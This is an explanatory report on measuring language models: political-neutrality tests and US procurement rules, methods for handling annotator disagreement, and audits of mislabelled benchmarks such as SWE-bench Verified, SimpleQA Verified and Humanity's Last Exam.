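Two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, were included in both tests, and neither looked neutral in the Swedish one. On neutral prompts, most of DeepSeek's texts argued only in favour of the proposal on 38 issues, and most of Grok's did so on 50. Most texts were neutral on only 11 issues for DeepSeek and 9 for Grok. These models therefore often took a side in both tests. The two tests' results differ much more for OpenAI, whose model may not have been the same version in both.

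The scoring also hides some slant in the Swedish results. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded whether a text supported the proposal as written. The proposals included "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax", and a model that enthusiastically supported both would be one-sided twice but could still end up in the political middle because the two slants offset each other. The prompts may also have encouraged agreement. The researchers' English example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and no model argued mainly against any proposal under neutral wording.

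Their comparison with political parties has a further complication. For each issue, they gave a model an average position between −2 (only arguments against) and +2 (only arguments for). Parties had positions of −2, −1, +1 or +2, taken from Swedish voting guides. The distance between a model and a party is:

distance = average of |model's position − party's position| over 97 issues

A model that wrote only balanced texts would have a position of 0 on every issue. Its distance from a party would be the average strength of the party's positions, which would be 2 if the party always agreed or disagreed completely and 1 if it always did so mildly. The model would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever its politics. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant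 for any model.

Grok's position is clearer on certain issues. On introducing a third legal gender, it scored −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. It was also far more supportive than the others of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. The models were given identical tasks, so the choice of party scale cannot explain these large gaps.

The country also matters. Other researchers used similar writing tasks in the United States and found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Swedish politics is generally further to the left, which would put the same text nearer the centre there. But in neighbouring Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. The Danish team used a questionnaire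 from the publisher Altinget, whose Swedish questionnaire supplied some of the Chalmers issues. Recommending a vote and writing an essay are very different tasks, and a model can be partisan in one and balanced in the other.

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the Chalmers classifications, and human coders had not yet checked them. The Decoder objects that some of the positions the Post categorizes as right-leaning conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so presenting both sides would not always be an improvement.

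### The American government's definition

For companies that sell to the American government, the definition of neutrality has contractual consequences. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Executive Order 14319, allows agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- *Truth-seeking*: the model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty.
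- *Ideological neutrality*: the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The government argues that ideological aims can make outputs less accurate. The order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also says that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This argument concerns what the government may demand as a customer, and it does not depend on the state defining neutrality for everyone.

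The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, tells agencies how to apply the order. It repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which the order had used as an example of a forbidden dogma. An evaluator who checked only for that example would miss slant in the other direction, so the shorter wording is closer to neutrality as the six tests define it.

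M-26-04 requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model's development and testing, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests. The memorandum gives an example of such a test, which uses pairs of political prompts as Anthropic does, but it sets no passing score. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

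The neutrality principle concerns what developers intend and disclose more than what models write. A model with an unintended left lean from its training data does not clearly violate the ban on building in partisan judgements. None of the six tests could detect a violation on its own, because they measure outputs, not intentions.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies, then drafted a standard contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments in which companies objected to it. They found terms such as "unbiased AI principles" vague, and firms that resell or host other companies' models said they could not answer for models they did not control. One trade group wrote that such contractors cannot in general "guarantee model neutrality".

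The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias. The government may still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

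The change largely addresses the complaint that contractors cannot guarantee neutrality. The complaint about vagueness still applies, because the reported terms do not specify how the government will measure bias. A vendor offering an OpenAI model could not tell from these terms whether the government's test would resemble the Washington Post's or the one from Chalmers.

### Approximating neutrality

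Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no definition can deliver complete neutrality, which they take to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give four theoretical reasons:

1. Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares.
2. There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position.
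3. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can fully verify neutrality. The consequences of an action are uncertain, and a decision-maker's true intentions are hidden.

Neutrality faces practical obstacles. Training data can be slanted, and because language models' outputs are partly random, a single answer can be biased even if the average is not.

The voting age illustrates the second and third reasons. In a country where people vote at 18, recommending 17 would be taking a position as much as recommending 16 would. Refusing to discuss the question would slightly help those who want to keep the current law. The fourth reason is a problem for the American order, which depends on what developers intended.

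These arguments are convincing against neutrality in every sense at once, but they do not show that every answer is equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. The arguments also do not rule out meeting one specified standard of neutrality. Stray and colleagues show that a point of maximum equal approval exists under mild assumptions, mainly that the frontier is continuous and that each side has answers it likes better than the other side does. Someone who rejects compromise on school vouchers can still deny that this point should be called neutral.

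Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality:

| Applies to | Technique | What happens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines | The user gets no help |
| One answer | Avoidance | It offers related facts instead | The facts may confuse or hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide what is reasonable |
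| One answer | Output transparency | It labels its answer as biased | The bias remains |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets much the same answer | Users have less control |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model with a matching bias | Views do not get impartial treatment |
| One system | System transparency | The developer discloses the model's bias | The bias remains |
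| All systems | Diversity | Models with different biases compete | Any one model may be slanted |

Some of these techniques conflict. Uniform neutrality is close to invariance across users, but reflective neutrality requires answers to vary with the user's politics and so would fail an invariance test. The American rules lean towards system transparency, since the order lets vendors disclose ideological judgements through documents such as a model's standing instructions.

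It is hard to avoid sending any political signal, even by declining to take a position. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, a model might reply that schools currently receive 30%. Fisher and colleagues note that a reader could take the reply as an endorsement of current spending, even if the figure is accurate and the model has recommended nothing.

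## When annotators disagree

Developers often need labels for judgements that depend partly on people's values, such as whether an online comment is toxic. They usually ask several annotators and look for agreement, one of the four sources of labels that Högberg and colleagues distinguish. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the other four may have made a mistake, or the comment may have more than one right label.

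### A vote of six to four

When six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the usual practice is to record the majority label, "toxic". A comment that all ten called toxic would get the same label, so the disagreement is lost. A *soft label* records the share of votes, here 0.6, which distinguishes the two comments but does not show who voted which way or why.

If 60% of annotators label an item "toxic", a model that answers "toxic" is 100% accurate against the majority label but disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 40% of the time. No other answer would do better. Answering "not toxic" would disagree with 60% of the annotators, and answering "toxic" at random 60% of the time would disagree in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of cases.

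Small panels make the majority label unstable as well. Kohli (2026) notes in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that most language datasets have only three to five labels per item. If 60% of a large population would call the comment toxic, a random panel of three would vote "not toxic" 35% of the time, and a panel of five would do so 32%.

### Dawid and Skene's method

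A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight, even though some are more careful than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing the true answers. Their case was medical: several doctors record a patient's history, their records differ, and nobody can look up the truth. The method has four steps:

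1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Estimate how common each label is, and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each kind.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the numbers settle.

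Step 3 multiplies how common a label is by the chance that each annotator would have answered as they did if that label were true. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case with two categories, which could be "toxic" and "not toxic". Toxic comments make up 20% of the total:

| Annotator | Says "toxic" when it is | Says "toxic" when it is not | Vote on this comment |
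|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Toxic |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Toxic |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Not toxic |

toxic: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

not toxic: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability that the comment is toxic is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators voted "toxic". The probability is low because toxic comments are rare and those two annotators often vote "toxic" wrongly.

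An invented example shows how the repetition works. Ana, Ben and Carl label 100 comments, half of them toxic. They all agree on 50. Ana disagrees with the other two on 10, Ben on 20 and Carl on 20. For simplicity, assume that each of them is as accurate on toxic comments as on harmless ones.

| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Carl's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
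| 1 (majority vote) | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 45% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% | 52% |
| Settled | 95% | 72% | 72% |

The method starts with the majority label for each comment but eventually adopts Ana's labels. She agrees with Ben on 70 comments and with Carl on 70, but they agree with each other on only 60. If the three make their mistakes independently, the best explanation is that Ana is the most accurate. The estimates change slowly, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

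The method also copes with some bad annotators. Someone who says "toxic" 90% of the time whatever the comment has no effect on the result, because the same factor multiplies both sides. Someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, provided that most of the others are honest. In a test on items with known labels, reported in slides from EACL, a language processing conference, the method got about 93% right, three percentage points more than majority voting.

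It rests on two assumptions, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out. Each item has one true label, and annotators err independently once that label is fixed. Difficult items break the independence assumption, because they mislead many people at once. A later model called GLAD therefore adds a term for how easy each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

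chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

Adding such a term does not fix the assumption that each item has one true label. Suppose Ben tolerates rough language, Carl objects to it and Ana is somewhere in between. Ana would again agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. The method would rate her as highly accurate, even though she agrees with them more often only because her tolerance is moderate.

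### Variation as information

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should often keep annotators' differing labels. She accepts majority labels for questions on which people largely agree, such as the capital of Italy, but objects to them where several answers are plausible. For example, if someone is asked "Everything ok?" and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators must decide whether the reply means yes or no.

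Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Her term *human label variation* covers ambiguous items, unsure annotators, real differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers. It excludes slips of attention, which remain errors. She cites a study of textual inference that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. She asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels along with the final label.

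Annotators also disagree on questions that look purely factual. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite work in which annotators differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, although Plank uses whether an image contains a bird as an example of an easy question. Clearer instructions could settle that disagreement. The paper also cites an experiment in which annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it had the features the code banned. The annotators apparently considered what would happen to the wearer, so part of the variation came from the purpose they imagined for the labels.

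Plank's argument shows that variation in labels can be legitimate, but it does not establish which labels in a given dataset reflect legitimate disagreement and which are mistakes. In the vote of six to four, any of the four annotators in the minority might have clicked the wrong button.

### Asking the annotators again

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate errors from variation by asking annotators to review their own work. Four annotators read 500 pairs of a text and a statement and labelled whether the text implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a sentence explaining each. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether the explanations for all 1,933 labels made sense, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if no annotator who gave it still thought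 their own explanation made sense.

In one pair, the text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as 5 dollars. In the first round, the four annotators used all three labels: "implied", "contradicted" and "neither". All four later approved "neither", since the text gives no maximum price. They also all rejected "implied", even the person who had chosen it. The annotator who had chosen "contradicted" withdrew it, although two colleagues found the explanation for it sensible. Under the definition, both "implied" and "contradicted" are errors.

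| | Before review | Approved by their own author | Approved by most colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained labels | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators withdrew 11% of their explained labels, so some of the disagreement was error. Much of it remained, since the items still averaged 1.5 labels that someone would defend. The rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence, because removing labels that colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement. The researchers also drew the items from a collection chosen for its disagreement, so the figures do not show how common variation is in ordinary data.

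### A measurement model with one truth or many

Chew and colleagues use these data to test a model that divides the error in a label into three parts. For annotator i, item j and occasion t:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

- Y is the observed label and μ is the true one.
- β is the *difficulty of the item*. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", anyone might wonder whether the bird or the cage does the talking.
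- ρ is the *annotator's tendency*. Someone without medical knowledge may keep rejecting true claims about vitamin D.
- σ is *momentary noise*. A tired annotator may mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" false, having marked it true earlier.

Labels such as "toxic" are not numbers, so the sum represents the annotator's tendency to label the item correctly, and a standard curve converts it into a probability. The true label and the difficulty both depend only on the item, so the observed labels are not enough to tell them apart. An evaluator therefore has to choose a true label first. Chew and colleagues use the label that received the most approvals in the second round.

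The other version of the model gives each annotator an individual truth:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared interpretation and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable departure from it. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never, and both would be right by their own standards. Annotators can still mislabel a comment by their own standards, for example if they consider sarcasm offensive but fail to notice it.

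Chew and colleagues first counted errors under each version. With one truth per item, any label that differed from the consensus was an error. The odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items, for which annotators had approved more than one label. For a typical annotator, that raises the chance of an error from about 6% to about 35%. The increase partly follows from this definition of error, because an item with two approved labels has at least one that differs from the consensus.

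With individual truths, an error is a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected. Under this definition, ambiguity reduced the odds of an error by 32%, so people tended to stand by their labels on items that divided the group. Errors also varied much more between annotators (a standard deviation of 1.19 on the model's scale) than between items (0.05), whereas with one truth they varied more between items (0.74) than between annotators (0.30).

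The estimate of momentary noise, 0.22, is less trustworthy because the two "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same annotation, not two sittings. One of them counts a label as free of error even when it differs from the consensus and the annotator who gave it has rejected it.

To decide which version fits a task, Chew and colleagues model how one annotator, the judge, responds to a label from another, the labeller:

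log-odds of approval = average + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

If there is one truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because some are hard for everyone. If there are individual truths, it should come from the people, and certain pairs should keep approving each other's labels. These are the results for 7,710 judgements:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
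|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

The table supports a mixture more clearly than it supports Chew and colleagues' conclusion that individual truths describe the task better. Their criterion for individual truths is that the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance, but together they are about a quarter of it. The largest figure, for judges, may only mean that some people say "makes sense" more readily than others. The pairs include each annotator judging their own labels, so some of the pair variance could come from people favouring their own work. With four annotators, all the estimates about people are rough. Chew and colleagues warn that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and that the test gives evidence of individual truths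 but doesn't prove them.

The approach is still useful because the two versions call for different remedies. If the items cause the disagreement, developers should rewrite the instructions or clarify the items. If the annotators cause it, more labels will not resolve it, and an evaluator should compare the model's output with the whole range of annotators' answers.

### Scoring a model against a range of labels

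A simple way to make that comparison is the *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

distance = ½ × sum of |model's share − annotators' share| over all labels

For the comment with six votes to four, a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 70% has a distance of ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 100% has a distance of 0.4, which is also the share of annotators who did not vote "toxic".

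The distance can be small even when a prediction has a serious omission. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that predicts shares of 70%, 30% and 0% for three answers. If the real shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is only 0.1, but the model has predicted 0% for an answer that one person in ten chose. The human shares are estimates too. With ten annotators, a share of 60% is compatible with roughly 30% to 90% in the wider population.

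The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Kohli trained the same model on majority labels and on soft labels from 100 annotators per item, using the same kind of inference task as VariErr:

| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Calibration error against the majority (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Squared distance from the annotators' shares (lower is better) | 0.118 | 0.079 |
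| Correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The model trained on majority labels looks better calibrated only because calibration is measured against the majority label. Suppose annotators split 62%, 25% and 13%, and a model reports exactly those shares. Its top answer matches the majority label every time, so the standard calculation treats 62% as too low. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) rejects this kind of calibration error for the same tasks because the measure uses only the most likely label.

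Kohli also tested a cheaper substitute for soft labels, which adds the same amount of doubt to every majority label. It brought the probability the model gave each label closer to the share of annotators who chose it, but did not make the model better at identifying which items people disagree about. With soft labels, about ten annotators per item were enough for most of the improvement in matching the shares, but improving the correlation with disagreement took 20 to 50.

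*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that scored systems on how well they predicted both the distribution of labels for each item and what each named annotator would say. The organisers dropped their earlier metric, cross-entropy, because it behaves oddly. For example, a perfect prediction scores 0 on a unanimous comment but 0.97 bits on one with votes split six to four. They replaced it with the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the answers are. If everyone rates a remark 5 out of 6 for sarcasm, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction of 6 and 4 for a prediction of 1, while the Manhattan distance is 2 for both.

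| Dataset and measure | Best system | Always the most frequent answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony: distance from the distribution | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Irony: error on individual annotators | 29% | 32% | 50% |
| VariErr: distance from the distribution | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| VariErr: error on individual annotators | 12% | 35% | 50% |

The best system predicted individual annotators' judgments of irony only slightly better than a program that predicted the same answer for everyone. The VariErr result looks much stronger, but the leading systems on that dataset also used the annotators' written explanations, which may have made the labels easier to predict. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system can predict the views of annotators it has not seen before.

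Scores like these need to be compared with how much humans differ from each other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found a total variation distance of 0.57 between GPT-5's labels and those of human annotators on fine-grained categories. This is better than it seems, because two groups of humans differed by 0.45, and random labels differed from the human ones by 0.75. With broader categories, the distances were 0.33 for GPT-5 and 0.19 between humans, so the model had more room to improve. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports that every model it tested matched human distributions less closely when judging statements about images than about texts.

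### Prejudice among the annotators

As in the example of the recruitment firm, a model that matches its annotators perfectly also copies their prejudices. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black content as toxic. It also found that scores for such content from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector, were closer to those annotators' ratings. If the four people who voted "not toxic" did so out of prejudice, a soft label of 0.6 gives their prejudice 40% of the weight in what is treated as the correct answer.

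Returning to majority labels would not solve this. If six of the ten annotators were prejudiced, the majority label would reflect only their view. Dawid and Skene's method could make matters worse by rating the other four as unreliable. Fleisig and colleagues similarly point out that an annotator far from the average label is biased in the statistical sense, but the average may be the prejudiced judgement. Asking people to review their own labels would not help much either, since a prejudiced annotator will probably still stand by the label a month later.

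The label also depends on who is in the panel. Suppose four of the ten annotators belong to the group that the comment insults, and all four call it toxic. Two of the other six agree, which gives the vote of six to four. If the group makes up 10% of a country's population and people inside and outside it hold these opinions at the same rates, 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 33% = 40% of the population would call the comment toxic, and the majority label would change to "not toxic". Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a common source of annotators, are disproportionately white and young. They also cite evidence that combined labels agree most with white annotators.

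A soft label is therefore best read as a record of how particular people voted, in this case that six of these ten annotators called the comment toxic. That record can be accurate without establishing that the comment is 60% toxic or that the four dissenters had a good reason. Evidence or expert consensus can overrule annotators on a factual claim, but for toxicity somebody has to decide whose judgement should count. Publishing the votes by group at least lets others see and challenge that decision. Plank accepts that this also carries risks, because amplifying some voices may harm other people.

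A website must either remove the comment or leave it up. Fleisig and colleagues point out that even researchers who collect varied opinions have few ways to judge a single output like this except by comparing it with the combined label. A site that removes anything at least half of a representative panel calls toxic would keep this comment, while a site that gives the insulted group the deciding vote would remove it. The two sites could make these different decisions using the same model, even if it correctly predicted what each annotator would say.

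## When the answer is missing or the yardstick is wrong

People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, but the year a bridge opened is a matter of fact. The reference label may still give the wrong year, or nobody may have recorded it. Evaluators can often work out how much wrong or missing labels distort a score if they know something about how the errors arose.

### Scores against wrong labels

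Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. The labels are right 90% of the time, and the model's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. An output matches its label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The model therefore appears to be 86% accurate. A perfect model would appear to be 90% accurate, because it would disagree with every wrong label. Measured differences between models shrink too. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 82%, so a real gap of five points looks like four.

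An evaluator who knows that 90% of the labels are right can reverse the calculation: (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95. This works only if the errors are independent. They often aren't, because a model may have learned from data with the same mistakes. The general rule is:

score − true accuracy = share of wrong labels repeated − share of wrong labels answered correctly

Both shares are out of all the questions. Here are four models tested on 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong labels:

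| Model | True accuracy | Wrong labels repeated | Wrong labels answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Makes independent errors | 95% | 5 | 95 | 86% |
| Errs only where the labels do | 95% | 50 | 50 | 95% |
| Copies the labels | 90% | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The least accurate model gets the highest score. A test flatters any model that repeats more than half of the wrong labels.

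OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar case. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, and a model passes a task if its code passes hidden tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so correct code failed. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unstated setting, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the reference solutions or task descriptions from memory, so a model that was better at programming but had never seen them might have scored lower.

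### From SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, had 4,326 questions. Researchers at Google reduced it to 1,000 and called the result SimpleQA Verified. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, give incorrect labels as one reason for the revision, but they removed most of the questions for other reasons:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
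|---|---|---|
| Shared a source document with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 | 2,664 |
| The source's publisher restricts use by AI companies | 809 | 1,855 |
| Too many questions with that topic or type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Sources conflicted, or the question was ambiguous | 145 | 1,073 |
| Leading models all answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

The original test had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, for example. Only 145 of the 3,326 removals, about 4%, were for doubtful answers. But the researchers checked for conflicting sources only after the earlier cuts, and those 145 were 12% of the questions they checked. They also corrected some labels without removing the questions, and the 12% excludes these. The share of doubtful answers in the original test may still be below 12%, because the earlier steps favoured questions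 that three leading models had all answered wrongly, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

Changing how exact an answer must be can also change a score. When the researchers replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. Removing the 73 easiest questions then lowered the score to 55.6%, close to the model's 55.1% on the original test.

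### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts in many fields. The exam accepted only questions that leading models failed, which also favors questions with wrong labels. If 5% of the submitted questions have wrong labels, and models fail all of those and 20% of the others, then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21% of the accepted questions have wrong labels.

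*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of expert disagreement with the exam's answers at 15.4%. The rate was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by models and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. One question with a wrong answer asked what share of proposed words a language model should accept when the same model proposes them. The exam's answer was "less than 1", because of tiny rounding differences between computer operations, but in theory the answer is exactly 1.

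These are the results for the questions without images. "Edited questions" are those with a change to the question or the answer:

| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Edited questions, before | Edited questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
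| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gain on the whole exam is about a quarter of the gain on the edited questions, so roughly a quarter of the questions must have needed such an edit. The ranking of these models did not change, though some gaps narrowed. All six did better on the edited questions than on the revised exam as a whole. The exam's selection process would explain this, since easy questions could get in only if their labels were wrong.

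The revised labels may also contain errors. The auditors used models' answers as evidence, so a mistake shared by many models could have influenced a correction. The audit also comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than most of the others.

### What other audits found

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Claude flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. The faults included wrong reference answers, vague instructions and missing software. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models.

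The 25.7% figure itself comes from an imperfect model. The researchers compared an earlier version of their auditor with three lists of faults that people had documented. By the strict standard, 41% to 58% of its findings matched the lists (its precision), and it found 63% to 83% of the listed faults (its recall). The number of real faults equals the number reported, times precision, divided by recall. If the same precision and recall applied to all 168 benchmarks, the true share would be between about 13% and 22%. This range is probably too low, because the lists were incomplete and some of the unmatched findings were real faults.

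The number of labeling errors found in a dataset can depend heavily on the auditor. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looks for errors in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two model responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 wrong labels. The number was 118 when at least two of three models had to agree, and 38 when all three had to.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answers to 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published answers, re-examined every objection. The two agreed that 125 of the questions had faults. Removing those questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. The 125 are 20% of the questions checked, but the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because most of the 612 were questions that leading models disagreed on or that every model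 had missed.

Errors can also spread from one test to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces some wrong labels to older datasets that developers had copied into new benchmarks. Land's method finds suspicious questions from the pattern of models' answers. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. An earlier method, described in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), missed more errors. Experts found errors in 41% of the image labels it had flagged, but also in 16% of 1,000 that it had not.

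A replacement benchmark may be no better. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. By that estimate, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because only about 70% of all tasks are sound. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete code passes. Human reviewers found this fault more often than OpenAI's automated process did.

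The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so it was likely to miss weak tests that accept bad code. Models usually pass tasks with such tests. An auditor also has to check a random sample of the tasks a model passed to find them.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

In some cases the decision being evaluated determines which labels exist. For example, when judges decide which defendants to release before trial, the court learns whether the released defendants are arrested again, but not what the detained defendants would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

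Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them, or 20%, are arrested before trial. A model would also release 700, including 600 the judge released and 100 the judge detained. The records show 90 arrests among the 600, but not how many of the 100 would have been arrested if released.

An evaluator might estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This assumes that the judge knew nothing relevant beyond those records. If the judge detained some defendants partly because of threats they made in court, those defendants may be more dangerous than released defendants with similar records, and the estimate would make the model look better than it is.

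A safer method is to calculate *bounds*. If none of the 100 would have been arrested, the model's arrest rate would be 90/700, or 13%. If all of them would have been, it would be 190/700, or 27%. The bounds assume only that the existing records are right, but here they are too wide to show whether the model is better than the judge. The break-even point is 50 arrests among the 100, below which the model has fewer arrests than the judge.

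Evaluators can learn more by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that two judges see similar defendants:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Released | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| Arrested after release | 225 | 140 | 85 |
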